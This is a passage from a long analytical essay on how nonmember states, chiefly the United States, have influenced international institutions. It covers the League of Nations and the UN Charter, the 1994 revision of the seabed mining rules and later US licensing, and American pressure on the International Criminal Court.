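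American absence mattered more when the League imposed sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia in October 1935. Members restricted trade but left out oil, which Italy's army needed. American law banned arms sales to both sides but allowed oil sales, and oil shipments to Italy rose even though the Roosevelt administration asked companies to limit them. In February 1936, League experts advised that an oil embargo could work in about three and a half months if the United States limited its exports to their earlier level. Members who doubted that the United States would do this had a reason to delay an embargo.

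But Britain and France had other reasons too. They feared a war with Italy and wanted its help against Germany. They also left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships, though they could have closed it without American help. League members lifted the sanctions in July 1936. According to a New Zealand parliamentary paper's summary of his remarks, the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, called both the League's lack of universality and its failure to act early in a crisis "a great drawback". American absence weakened the sanctions and so damaged the League, but it does not count as reshaping because the United States had not set out to save Mussolini.

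The United States did join one part of the League system, the International Labour Organization (ILO), which drafts treaties on working conditions and was created by the same peace treaty as the League. Lodge had wanted the country to stay out of the ILO unless Congress later passed an act or joint resolution arranging for American representation. In June 1934 Congress passed a joint resolution authorizing membership, on the understanding that the country took on no duties under the Covenant. The United States joined in August, and the ILO did not have to redesign itself to admit it.

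A joint resolution needs only a simple majority in each house, so the 52 senators who supported the Court five months later would have been enough to pass one in the Senate. How a president sought approval at home could therefore matter more than the terms the members offered.

### Latecomers that did join: Germany and the Soviet Union

Germany had asked to help write the League's rules. In May 1919 its delegation sent the victors a 66-article scheme for a league. The victors replied that their own Covenant was "much more practical". They also left Germany off the list of original members. Germany joined in September 1926 and received a permanent seat on the Council.

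Germany had some leverage because the Locarno treaties of 1925, which guaranteed its western borders, would take effect only when it joined the League. German leaders worried that Article 16 might draw their disarmed country into a war with the Soviet Union. The other Locarno powers gave them a written interpretation under which each member had to help only as far as its military and geographical position allowed. This was close to an exemption, although it applied in principle to every member.

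The Council could add permanent members with the approval of a majority of the Assembly, so Germany's seat did not require an amendment either. But Brazil, which wanted a permanent seat for itself, blocked Germany's entry in March 1926 and then gave notice that it would leave. On the day Germany entered, members raised the number of elected Council seats from six to nine, partly to satisfy other disappointed states.

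The Soviet Union accepted the existing Covenant and joined in September 1934, also with a permanent Council seat, when several members wanted its support against Nazi Germany. The Council expelled it in December 1939 for attacking Finland. Germany and the Soviet Union both gained the rank of a founding power by joining, and Germany also obtained a softer reading of the sanctions rule, but neither changed the text of the main obligations. The United States could have taken its permanent seat at any time by ratifying the Covenant, so prestige did not keep it away.

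### From the League to the United Nations

In 1944 officials from the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China met at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington to draft proposals for an organization to replace the League. The American government had prepared much of the material. A conference in San Francisco turned the proposals into the United Nations Charter in 1945, and the League's Assembly dissolved the League in April 1946.

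Wright (1945), in *The Dumbarton Oaks Proposals and the League of Nations Covenant*, compared the draft with the Covenant clause by clause. He thought the shift from advice to binding decisions was fundamental. The main differences between the two councils, as the Charter finally settled them, were these:

| | League Council | UN Security Council in 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent members | British Empire, France, Italy and Japan; Germany and the Soviet Union later; American seat never taken up | United States, Britain, Soviet Union, China and France |
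| Elected members | 4 at first, 11 from 1936 | 6 |
| Votes needed on matters of substance | Usually every member present | 7 of 11, including all five permanent members |
| Economic sanctions | Every member had to apply them immediately | Members must apply them when the Council decides |
| Armed force | Council could only recommend | Council can decide, using forces that states have agreed to supply |

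Some of these changes answered the Senate's objections of 1919. The Charter has no general promise, like the one in Article 10, to defend every member's territory. Sanctions no longer follow automatically from a breach, so the United States has to take part only after a Council decision, which it can veto. States supply troops under agreements that they ratify by their own constitutional procedures, which gave Congress the say that Lodge had demanded. The Charter also allows regional security arrangements, which protected the inter-American system that grew out of the Monroe Doctrine.

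Lodge would have been disappointed on other points. The Charter forbids the UN to intervene in domestic matters, but does not let each state decide which matters are domestic. The General Assembly divides the UN's expenses among the members. Lodge had complained about the British Empire's extra votes, and in 1945 the Soviet Union obtained separate seats for Ukraine and Belarus. The Security Council's power to bind members also went further than anything in the Covenant. The League's unanimity rule would have given the United States a veto too, but the Charter left most other states without one.

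The American government also handled the Senate differently. Wilson had taken no senators to Paris. Wright mentions that Senator Warren Austin joined the consultations that preceded the Dumbarton Oaks draft. Leading senators from both parties were delegates in San Francisco. The Charter was separate from the peace treaties, so senators could approve it without also accepting a disputed settlement with Germany. The Senate approved the Charter in July 1945 by 89 votes to 2.

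A sceptic would say that the Second World War gave the United States this opportunity, and that its absence from the League mattered little. The war discredited the League, ruined or weakened most of its leading members and made the United States by far the strongest economy. A country in that position would probably have led the redesign even if it had belonged to the League since 1920. The list of permanent members supports this view. Britain had been in the League throughout, the League had expelled the Soviet Union, and the United States had never joined, yet all three helped to write the new rules because they were winning the war. Italy and Japan had been founders of the League with permanent seats, but they received no permanent seats in the new organization.

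This objection is largely right about who led the drafting, but it explains less well why the draft contained particular safeguards for Congress. Other governments knew that the Senate had rejected the League and the Court and could reject the new organization too. That record made American warnings about the Senate more credible, and probably helped the United States obtain terms it might otherwise have had to argue harder for.

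## How did the United States get seabed mining rules rewritten in a treaty it had not signed?

The states that founded the regime for deep-seabed mining rewrote their treaty largely as the United States had demanded twelve years earlier, but the United States still did not join. The League's members had never rewritten the Covenant to bring the United States in.

The treaty is the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers most uses of the ocean, including navigation and fishing. Part XI deals with minerals on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, a region the convention calls "the Area". The best-known deposits are nodules that contain nickel, copper and cobalt. The convention treats the Area's minerals as the common heritage of humankind, so no state may claim them and an international body manages the mining.

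### What Part XI required in 1982

Part XI created this body, the International Seabed Authority, and every party to the convention belongs to it. Each member has one vote in the Assembly, and a Council of 36 members makes most of the specific decisions. The Authority was also to have its own mining arm, called the Enterprise. *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention* (Oxman, 1994) describes how the original text worked and what the American government disliked about it.

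The Assembly could set general policies, so developing countries could outvote the few states with the money and technology to mine. A private company applying for a mine site had to set aside a second area for the Authority. It then needed permission to produce, under a ceiling on total seabed output that protected countries mining the same metals on land. If companies competed for the limited quota, the Authority could choose among them. A successful company had to transfer mining technology to the Enterprise and to developing countries, and pay an annual fee of a million dollars. Governments had to help pay for the Enterprise's first mine. A later review conference could adopt amendments that would bind the United States without its consent.

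In January 1982 President Reagan said that most of the convention was acceptable, and that his administration would support ratification if the mining regime met six objectives. It would have to:

1. not deter the development of seabed minerals to meet demand;
2. assure access for present and future qualified miners, and prevent the Enterprise from monopolizing the resources;
3. give participating states a role in decisions that fairly reflected their interests and financial contributions;
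4. let no amendment take effect without the participating states' approval, which for the United States meant the Senate's consent;
5. set no other undesirable precedents for international organizations;
6. be likely to win the Senate's consent, which ruled out compulsory transfer of private technology and funding for national liberation movements.

American negotiators tried and failed to get these changes that year. In July, Reagan announced that the United States would not sign the treaty. Most other industrialized states signed but delayed ratifying it.

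### Fifteen meetings and a deadline

By 1990 the convention was approaching the sixty ratifications it needed to enter into force, and few had come from industrialized countries. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, the UN Secretary-General, invited about thirty interested states to informal talks that July. The International Seabed Authority's *Secretary-General's Informal Consultations on Outstanding Issues* (2002) collects the surviving papers and says the United States was sceptical at first.

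The participants identified nine areas of difficulty:

- costs to member states;
- the Enterprise;
- decision-making;
- the review conference;
- technology transfer;
- production limits;
- compensation for land-based producers;
- the financial terms of contracts;
- the environment.

Many of these issues matched the Reagan administration's objections. By early 1992 the participants broadly agreed on fairly detailed solutions for the first five. For the next three they settled on general principles, since nobody expected commercial mining soon. They later dropped the environment from the list because it was no longer controversial.

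From 1992 a new Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, opened the talks to every government, and between 75 and 90 delegations attended. In August 1993 representatives of eleven countries circulated an anonymous draft known as the "boat paper". The eleven included Brazil, Indonesia, Jamaica, Kenya and Nigeria, as well as Britain, Germany and the United States. Their draft became the basis of the final agreement, so American officials helped write the new rules for a treaty their country had refused to sign.

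On 16 November 1993 the convention received its sixtieth ratification, so it would take effect one year later. If the talks had not finished by then, Part XI would have applied as written. The Authority would have started work with few industrialized members, and any change to the rules would have had to go through the convention's amendment procedure. Developing countries risked having an Authority with little money and few companies to regulate, while industrialized countries risked having no part in its first decisions.

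At the April 1994 meeting, delegates revised the draft as they debated it and had a new text by the last day. The Secretary-General described this as a unique feature of that round. They left the two hardest questions, Council voting and the Enterprise, until near the end. On 28 July 1994 the General Assembly adopted the agreement by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The United States co-sponsored the resolution.

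### The old rules and the new ones

The Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) reproduces the agreement in full. In section after section, the agreement lists provisions of the convention that "shall not apply". The table compares the main rules, using Oxman's account for the 1982 text.

| Matter | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
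| General policy | The Assembly sets it, with one vote per state | The Assembly sets it together with the Council, and on most matters can only accept the Council's recommendations or send them back |
| American seat on the Council | No guarantee, according to the White House | A seat for the state with the largest economy when the convention took effect |
| Ordinary Council decisions of substance | Two-thirds or three-quarters of the votes | Two-thirds of the votes, unless a majority in any one chamber objects |
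| Production | A ceiling, with permits that the Authority hands out | Ceiling and permits "shall not apply"; trade rules against subsidies replace them |
| Technology | Companies must transfer it | The duty "shall not apply"; states promise to help buyers obtain it on commercial terms |
| Mining contracts | The Authority may choose among qualified applicants | First come, first served, for applicants who meet set standards |
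| The Enterprise | Governments finance its first mine | No duty to finance it; it must start with joint ventures and obey the same rules as companies |
| Miners' fees | A million dollars a year, plus a fee to apply | A fixed annual fee only once commercial production starts, at a level the Council sets; the application fee falls by half to $250,000 |
| Budget | No Finance Committee | A Finance Committee of 15, including the five largest contributors, decides by consensus |
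| Review conference | It can impose amendments | The provisions "shall not apply"; changes need consensus in the Council |

The drafters reserved the Council seat without naming a country. The seat goes to the state that had the largest economy "on the date of entry into force of the Convention", which was 16 November 1994. That state was the United States, and because the date is fixed, another country cannot take the seat by later overtaking the US economy. The United States must join before it can use the seat.

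The agreement gave American companies particular protection. Several consortia had already explored the seabed under the American mining law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. The agreement treats such a firm as qualified if its government certifies that it has spent at least $30 million on research and exploration, a tenth of it on the site in question. The firm must also get terms no less favourable than those of investors who had registered under the convention.

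Another clause limits delay by giving the Council two years to finish the necessary regulations once a state says that one of its companies intends to apply to mine. If the Council misses the deadline while an application is pending, it must still consider the application and provisionally approve it on the basis of the convention and the agreement.

The agreement kept parts of Part XI, under which the Authority still manages the minerals as a common heritage and companies still set aside areas for it. It also did not expressly forbid payments to liberation movements. Oxman considered this a minor problem, because any payment would need a consensus in the Council and changes in Africa and the Middle East had made payments less likely. He concluded that the agreement "substantially accommodates" American objections, a slightly more cautious judgment than Bellinger's later testimony that it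 met all of them. Oxman, too, wanted the United States to join.

### How a vote in the Council works

The 36 Council seats fall into five groups. Four seats, including the one reserved for the United States, go to major consumers or importers of the minerals. Another four go to leading investors in seabed mining and four to major exporters. Six go to developing countries with special interests, such as island or landlocked states, and the other eighteen are allocated to balance the whole Council geographically. Each group of four forms a chamber, and the developing countries in the last two groups together form a fourth chamber.

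Suppose all 36 Council members vote on whether to let the Enterprise operate independently, and the proposal gets 33 votes, more than the required 24. It still fails if the three opponents are the United States and two other members of the consumers' chamber, because they are a majority of that four-member chamber. Under the 1982 rules, 33 votes would have been enough, whether the decision required a two-thirds or three-quarters majority.

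The United States would need two allies in its own four-member chamber to block an ordinary decision. With only one, the proposal would pass 34 to 2, because two of four members is not a majority. A proposal would also pass if its three opponents belonged to three different chambers.

Protecting a mining application is even easier. Once the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission has recommended approval, the Council can reject the application only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in every chamber. Oxman wrote that three industrialized states in a four-member chamber could prevent a rejection, but under the agreement's wording two are enough if all four vote, because a two–two split is not a majority for rejection. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally sixty days, the application counts as approved.

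The United States would have an individual veto in the Finance Committee. As one of the largest contributors, it would be guaranteed a seat until the Authority could fund itself, and the committee decides substantive matters by consensus. The Council and the Assembly must base any decision that affects the budget on the committee's recommendations.

### Overriding a treaty that sixty states had ratified

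A General Assembly vote could not by itself change the obligations of states that had ratified the original text. In 1993 the negotiators considered four legal forms: a protocol amending the convention, an agreement on how to interpret it, temporary arrangements followed by a new conference, and an additional agreement covering the period before mining began. They wanted something legally binding that would not leave two sets of mining rules in force at once, and they had to respect the position of states that had already ratified.

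They called the result an agreement on the "implementation" of Part XI, although it removed large parts of Part XI. Article 2 makes the two texts a single instrument and gives the agreement precedence wherever they conflict. Under Article 4, any state that ratifies the convention after July 1994 automatically accepts the agreement as well, so new members could not choose the old rules. Nor can a state accept the agreement without the convention.

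Article 5 let states that had already ratified the convention sign the agreement under a simplified procedure. A state that did so became bound twelve months after the agreement's adoption unless it objected in writing, so it did not need a second ratification.

The agreement still could not formally enter into force until forty states had accepted it, including seven of the early investors in seabed mining, five of them developed countries. Until then, under Article 7, every state that had supported the agreement in the General Assembly would apply it provisionally from 16 November 1994, within the limits of its own laws, unless it gave notice that it would not. Part XI therefore never operated in its original form. A state that had ratified the convention in the 1980s and took no further step could argue that it had accepted only the old text, but the Authority would not operate under that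 text.

### Was American absence the cause?

The changes closely match demands that the United States had put on record twelve years earlier. Several details are also hard to explain without American influence. One clause referred to the country with the largest economy on a given date, which was the United States, and the clause on earlier spending fitted the American consortia. Russia abstained in July 1994, saying that the provisions for early investors discriminated in favour of the United States. That complaint from a rival is better evidence of American influence than American satisfaction with the outcome.

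The talks left no official record that might show why each government gave way. Negotiating without one meant that nobody was committed to a firm position, but it leaves historians with informal notes and participants' later accounts. Other explanations therefore need to be taken seriously.

Other industrialized states were also outside the treaty. According to the Authority's own history, without changes it would also have been impossible to secure the participation of Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Italy and the Soviet Union, among others. The Authority might have managed without the United States alone, but it would have had trouble finding money or miners without most of the industrialized world. The United States can claim only part of the credit for the removal of the production and technology rules, because they troubled other industrialized states too.

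Opinion had also moved towards markets. The General Assembly's resolution cites a "growing reliance on market principles" as a reason for re-evaluating the regime. Governments that were privatizing industries at home had less reason to defend production quotas and a publicly financed mining company. Negotiators might well have softened these rules even if Reagan had signed, though probably later and less completely.

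Mining was no longer expected to begin until the next century. Private investment had almost stopped, and the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries, increasingly accepted that the seabed was less promising than it had seemed in the 1970s. They were giving up rights to revenue that looked unlikely to arrive soon. Reopening the rules also disrupted very little, because there were no mines and no working Authority. The conditions for a bargain, set out earlier, were therefore unusually favourable.

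These causes explain why reform was possible and why it favoured markets, but not the reserved seat. The most reasonable reading is that the industrialized states' collective absence produced the reform, changed economic circumstances made it easier to agree to, and the United States, as the most important absentee, obtained some terms of its own. That is enough to count as reshaping, and it contradicts the strong claim.

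It is partly fair to object that the founding had not yet ended, because states adopted the agreement four months before the convention took effect. The United States rewrote a finished text that more than sixty states had ratified, but it did not have to overcome officials, companies and budgets that already depended on the old rules.

The case also fits poorly with the weak claim. The United States took part in the original negotiations but could not get these changes in 1982, then got them from outside the treaty by 1994. Its companies missed no seabed mining during those twelve years because the industry did not exist. Nobody can know whether the United States would have done as well if it had signed in 1982 and markets and mining prospects had then changed as they did.

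### The seat that the United States never took up

The United States signed the 1994 agreement the day after its adoption. That October, President Clinton sent the agreement and the Convention to the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Agreements Under the United Nations Convention* (2026), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended consent after hearings in 2003 and again in 2007, but the full Senate never voted. The committee held more hearings in 2012 and made no recommendation.

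After the agreement entered into force in 1996, a state that had been applying it provisionally could remain a provisional member of the Authority, with the same rights and dues as other members, while it tried in good faith to ratify. The United States was a provisional member, but the agreement did not allow this status after 16 November 1998. Since then the United States has been an observer without a vote, and it cannot obtain a mining contract from the Authority.

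Reagan's sixth objective was a treaty that the Senate was likely to approve, which the other governments could not guarantee. But their concessions helped win broad support. Virtually all the other industrialized states signed the agreement within months of its adoption, and by August 2026 the Authority had 171 member states and the European Union, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026).

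The United States gained less from the new rules than their text suggests, because only a member can use the reserved seat, the votes in the chamber and the place on the Finance Committee. A company that wanted a contract from the Authority had to find a government other than the United States to sponsor it. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that is now the leading applicant for an American permit, explored the Pacific seabed through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga.

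### Has the United States begun to license mining?

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to speed up federal licences and permits for seabed mining, including in areas beyond national jurisdiction. The order was based on the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act and did not mention the convention. The Authority replied that the mandate to regulate mining in the Area "rests solely" with it. The Metals Company then applied to the American government through a US subsidiary.

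Sources conflict on whether the United States has started licensing commercial seabed mining. In an article published online in October, Mathlouthi (2026) wrote that the country "has begun to license commercial recovery" of nodules in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico that interests companies most. But *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), a Reuters report of 9 November carried by Marine Technology News, says The Metals Company expected a decision on its exploration licence and commercial recovery permit by mid-December.

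Reuters is right. American law has several stages, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the agency in charge, had started on them without reaching the last:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| June | A second company, Deep Sea Minerals, says that NOAA has found its exploration application in "substantial compliance" |
| August | NOAA publishes The Metals Company's combined application for an exploration licence and a recovery permit |
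| Mid-September | The government still plans to begin issuing permits in the coming months |
| By 30 September | NOAA certifies an exploration application from The Metals Company, a step before a licence |
| 9 November | The company expects a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December |

Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026) reports the June step, and The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026) reports the August one. Edstrom's *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits* (2026) described the government's plans in September. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says the certification was the first under Trump and announces that the group and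 a Hawaiian partner were suing NOAA for withholding documents from the public.

In early December the decision on the recovery permit was still pending. Mathlouthi's phrase "begun to license" is accurate only if it means the government had started processing applications. In July the same group, the Center for Biological Diversity, used similar wording in *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), which says the United States "began licensing process" outside the Authority.

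A separate sale of exploration leases covered federal waters off American Samoa, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026) reported on 20 November that a company had bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres. The sale went ahead days after a court had ruled against the process, according to Euronews' *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling* (2026).

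A permit would not free the United States from all international rules. Mathlouthi argues that a state outside the convention must still prevent pollution, take due care and assess environmental effects in advance, because these duties have become customary law. On this view, the United States has these duties even though the convention's rules on who may mine do not bind it.

### How the Authority and its members have responded

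The members have not offered the United States new terms. They first targeted the companies that deal with both sides. The Council asked the Legal and Technical Commission to investigate whether contractors had broken their obligations, and insisted that the contractors and their sponsoring governments get a fair chance to reply.

The Metals Company's Nauru subsidiary held an exploration contract that was up for renewal in July 2026. In June it sued in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop the Authority from cancelling the contract, as AFP reported in Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator*. The Tonga subsidiary brought a parallel case. These were the first contentious cases before the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026). On 18 July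 the chamber issued interim orders on how the Authority should use its discretion, and left the main dispute for later.

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the Council then approved the contract extensions its commission had recommended. PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Nauru subsidiary's contract was among them. The 1994 agreement limited the Council's grounds for refusing. It provides that extensions of up to five years "shall be approved" if a contractor has tried in good faith to meet its obligations and either could not finish for reasons beyond its control or faces economic conditions that do not justify mining. Rules that the United States had sought for miners helped protect a company that was applying to Washington in order to bypass the Authority.

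The Authority has still not finished its mining code, the regulations under which it could authorize commercial extraction. In July 2025, three months after Trump's order, the Council completed a line-by-line reading of 107 draft regulations. Bottollier-Depois (2025) reported in *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure* that members were still far from agreement despite the American pressure. A year later they made progress on test mining, regional environmental plans and rules against monopolies, according to IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules*. The 2026 session still ended without a code, as dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026) reported, and the talks will continue into 2027.

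The American move could lead members to finish the code quickly, so that companies have a reason to stay with the Authority, or to resist rules that seem to reward the pressure. So far opposition to mining has remained strong. Hutchins (2026), in *Deep-sea mining talks end without a framework... again*, counted 43 governments in favour of a moratorium. The Council can adopt mining regulations only by consensus, a rule that the 1994 agreement kept, so a few determined members can hold up the code.

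The American position is also weaker than it was in the early 1990s. Most of the industrialized states that stayed out of the treaty with the United States then are now members, and some, including Britain, support a moratorium on seabed mining. American licensing could still hurt the Authority if companies leave the Authority and other governments accept the minerals they mine. That would give the United States a rival regime, whereas in 1994 it got the members to change the rules of the existing one.

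## Has outside pressure changed the International Criminal Court?

The International Criminal Court in The Hague tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. States adopted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in 1998, and it took effect in July 2002. The treaty now has 125 parties, but the United States, China, Russia and India are not among them. The Court can prosecute citizens of states that never joined, so staying out of the Rome Statute gives a state less protection than staying out of the seabed treaty, whose mining rules non-parties can mostly ignore.

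The United States has therefore had a lasting reason to pressure the Court from outside. This pressure may change the Court's rules, change how prosecutors and judges act under the existing rules, or reduce the Court's capacity to work. Only a change in the rules would clearly refute the strong claim.

### When the Court can try someone

The Rome Statute normally gives the International Criminal Court jurisdiction only if the crime took place on a party's territory or the accused is a party's national. A state that has not joined can accept the Court's jurisdiction by declaration, as Ukraine did before it became a party. The Court needs neither a link to a party nor a declaration if the UN Security Council refers a situation to it, as the Council did with Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011.

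The Court would have jurisdiction over an American soldier who tortured a prisoner in Afghanistan, because the crime took place in a country that joined in 2003. If the soldier did the same in Iraq, which is not a party, the Court would need a declaration from Iraq or a referral. It could still try a British soldier for a war crime in Iraq, because Britain is a party.

The Court must leave a case to national courts if a state with jurisdiction is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. Article 16 of the Rome Statute lets the Security Council suspend an investigation for twelve months at a time. Under Article 27, heads of state and other officials are not exempt from prosecution.

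The United States objects that a treaty cannot bind a state that has not consented to it. EJIL: Talk!'s *The US Sanctions Against the ICC* (2026) acknowledges that this echoes an old principle, since international courts normally judge a state only with its consent. But the International Criminal Court judges individuals, and a state has always been able to try foreigners for crimes on its own soil. Any state may also try certain atrocities wherever they took place. The Court's defenders argue that states can jointly give a court powers they already have. The Court has gone further, ruling in a case about Myanmar that the founding states could create an institution with legal standing towards non-members too. The article calls this reasoning "somewhat daring".

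### What the United States sought at Rome

The Clinton administration wanted a permanent court that could not try Americans without American consent. Security Council control over the Court's cases was one way to secure this, because the United States has a veto there. A 1994 draft by the UN's International Law Commission would have required the Council's permission before the Court took up a situation the Council was already handling. Under the final text, a case can proceed unless the Council acts to stop it, and any permanent member can veto that attempt.

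American negotiators won substantial concessions. National courts have priority over the Court, judges must approve investigations that the prosecutor initiates alone, and governments can protect national security information. The United States also influenced the definitions of the crimes and helped obtain Article 98, which limits when the Court may ask a state to hand over a suspect.

On the last day, the American delegation proposed barring the Court from trying a non-party's officials or soldiers for official acts without that state's consent. Norway moved to take no action on the proposal, and the conference agreed by 113 votes to 17, with 25 abstentions. The Statute then passed by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States, China and Israel voted against it. Consent was the main issue for American officials, but they also complained that a new party could exclude war crimes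 by its nationals from the Court's jurisdiction for seven years, while a non-party could not.

China objected to the Court's jurisdiction over non-parties and to the prosecutor's power to open cases. India abstained, partly because the Statute gave powers to the Security Council and did not ban nuclear weapons. Russia voted in favour and signed in 2000, but never ratified, and announced in 2016 that it would not become a party. Simmons (2009) notes in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court* that more than half the world's states had joined within eight years of the first ratification, despite opposition from all four.

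The founders had what Gruber calls go-it-alone power, meaning they could start the Court without the United States and leave the country worse off outside it. But joining would not have removed the risk to Americans. It would have extended the Court's jurisdiction to crimes on American territory and crimes by Americans anywhere, in return for one vote among many. So the United States had more reason to resist the Court than to join it.

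### The 2002 letter and the surrender agreements

President Clinton signed the Statute on 31 December 2000, the last day for signature, but advised his successor not to send it to the Senate until other states had met American concerns. In May 2002 the Bush administration wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the United States did not intend to become a party. The letter ended the limited duty that came with signing. It did not affect the Court's jurisdiction, and the Statute took effect two months later.

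The administration then asked governments one by one to promise never to surrender Americans to the Court. It relied on Article 98(2), which bars the Court from requesting a surrender that would break an agreement requiring the consent of a "sending State". Many European governments read this as covering only people a state had sent abroad officially, such as soldiers under a basing agreement. The American drafts generally covered all US nationals, including private citizens.

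By the State Department's count, more than a hundred states, including over forty parties to the Statute, signed agreements with the United States not to surrender Americans to the Court. More than fifty states publicly refused. Congress had backed the US request with a law that cut military aid to many parties unless they signed or received a waiver, and it later restricted some economic aid.

The political scientist Judith Kelley studied these choices in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?* (2007) to learn whether treaty commitments restrain states or whether states simply promise what they would do anyway. The American request was a useful test because it came after many governments had joined the Court and because refusing could be expensive. Kelley found that parties were more likely to refuse if they valued the Court highly or had a strong rule of law at home, which suggests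 that some governments cared about keeping the promise itself. But states that respect the law may also differ in other ways, so the study cannot completely separate that motive from their other interests.

The aid cuts also hurt American interests. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice compared the loss of military ties with friendly countries to shooting oneself in the foot, and Congress repealed the main restrictions on military aid between 2006 and 2008. Many of the agreements remain. They exempt people from enforcement in particular countries but do not change the Court's jurisdiction, and another country could still surrender the same person. Nobody has tested the agreements, because the Court has announced no warrant for an American.

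### Exemptions from the Security Council

In June 2002 the United States vetoed an extension of the UN mission in Bosnia and threatened other peacekeeping missions unless it was shielded from the Court. On 12 July the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1422, which asked the Court, for twelve months, not to begin or continue cases against people from countries that had not joined it over their part in operations the UN had set up or authorized. The Council relied on Article 16 of the Court's statute, although several of the Court's member states argued that the article was meant for particular cases, not for a whole class of people in advance.

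The Council renewed the exemption in June 2003 through Resolution 1487, but this time France, Germany and Syria abstained. The following spring, photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Secretary-General Kofi Annan urged the Council not to renew the exemption again. The United States could not find enough votes and withdrew its proposal in June 2004.

The United States obtained narrower exemptions that did not expire. When the UN Security Council referred Darfur to the Court in 2005, the United States abstained instead of using its veto. Under the resolution, personnel from countries other than Sudan that had not joined the Court would answer only to their own country's courts for acts arising from UN or African Union operations there. The Libya referral of 2011 contained a similar clause.

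These exemptions met specific American demands, and American influence is easy to trace. The United States obtained them through its founder's veto in the United Nations, not from the Court's members, and so limited a regime it had not joined. A power that skipped a regime's founding could not do the same without a similar position elsewhere.

### Why non-parties escape the crime of aggression

The Rome conference listed aggression among the Court's crimes but left its definition and the conditions for prosecuting it until later. The parties settled both at a conference in Kampala, Uganda, in 2010. Aggression is a leadership crime, covering people who direct a state's use of armed force in manifest violation of the UN Charter.

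Under Article 15 bis(5), the Court cannot prosecute aggression committed by nationals of a non-party or on its territory unless the Security Council refers the situation. The Court can investigate Russians for war crimes in Ukraine, but it cannot try Russian leaders for the decision to invade, because Russia can veto a referral.

The United States, Russia and China attended as observers. The American delegation had returned to the Court's meetings in 2009 after years away, and it lobbied hard. At Kampala it won the exclusion, but not the Security Council monopoly over aggression cases that it preferred. If the Council makes no finding of aggression within six months, the prosecutor can go ahead with the approval of the Court's judges.

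Several parties also wanted a narrow rule. Britain and France, which have Security Council vetoes, had favoured Council control. Under Article 15 bis(4), a party can opt out of the Court's jurisdiction over its own acts of aggression. Without an exclusion for non-parties, a state outside the treaty could have faced charges that a party could avoid by filing a declaration, which would have been hard to defend.

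This reply explains why the exclusion found support, but it doesn't rule out the outsiders' influence. The parties that feared prosecution already had the opt-out, so they did not need Article 15 bis(5). Its main beneficiaries were large states outside the treaty, whose acquiescence members had reason to want. American pressure and the caution of several parties probably both favored the exclusion. It is the best evidence that outsiders have influenced the Court's own rules, although it limited a newly defined crime and did not reduce the jurisdiction agreed in 1998.

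Members could begin using the aggression rules in July 2018, and reviewed them at a special session in New York in July 2025. Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu proposed giving the Court the same reach over aggression as over its other crimes, which would have ended the exclusion. Britain, France, Canada, Japan and New Zealand were among the parties that resisted, and members postponed the question to a session in 2029. Only 46 of the 125 parties had ratified the Kampala amendments by December 2024, so support for a strong rule was limited even among members.

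### Did pressure stop the Afghanistan investigation?

The Afghanistan investigation is the closest the Court has come to prosecuting Americans. In November 2017 the Court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, asked to investigate crimes by the Taliban, Afghan forces, American troops and the CIA. The United States threatened the Court and, in early April 2019, revoked her visa. A week later the judges refused her request. They accepted, according to a statement by her office (International Criminal Court, 2019), that there was a reasonable basis to believe grave crimes had occurred, but decided that an investigation would not serve "the interests of justice".

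The judges rejected the investigation mainly for a practical reason. Truthdig's *World Court Judges Reject Afghanistan War Crimes Probe* reported that they thought prosecutions unlikely to succeed because the United States, the Afghan authorities and the Taliban would not cooperate. The human rights federation FIDH accused them of bowing to pressure from the Trump administration. Even by the judges' own account, the American refusal to cooperate had helped defeat the request. But in March 2020 the Court's appeals judges reversed the decision and authorized the investigation.

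The United States responded with sanctions on Bensouda and one of her senior colleagues, which the Biden administration lifted in April 2021. That September, a new prosecutor, Karim Khan, announced that he would focus on the Taliban and Islamic State's Afghan branch and give less priority to the rest, including alleged American crimes. He cited limited resources and the scale of the two groups' crimes. The judges allowed the investigation to resume in October 2022, after finding that Afghanistan was not carrying out genuine investigations of its own (the International Criminal Court's *ICC judges authorise Prosecution to resume investigation in Afghanistan* (2022)).

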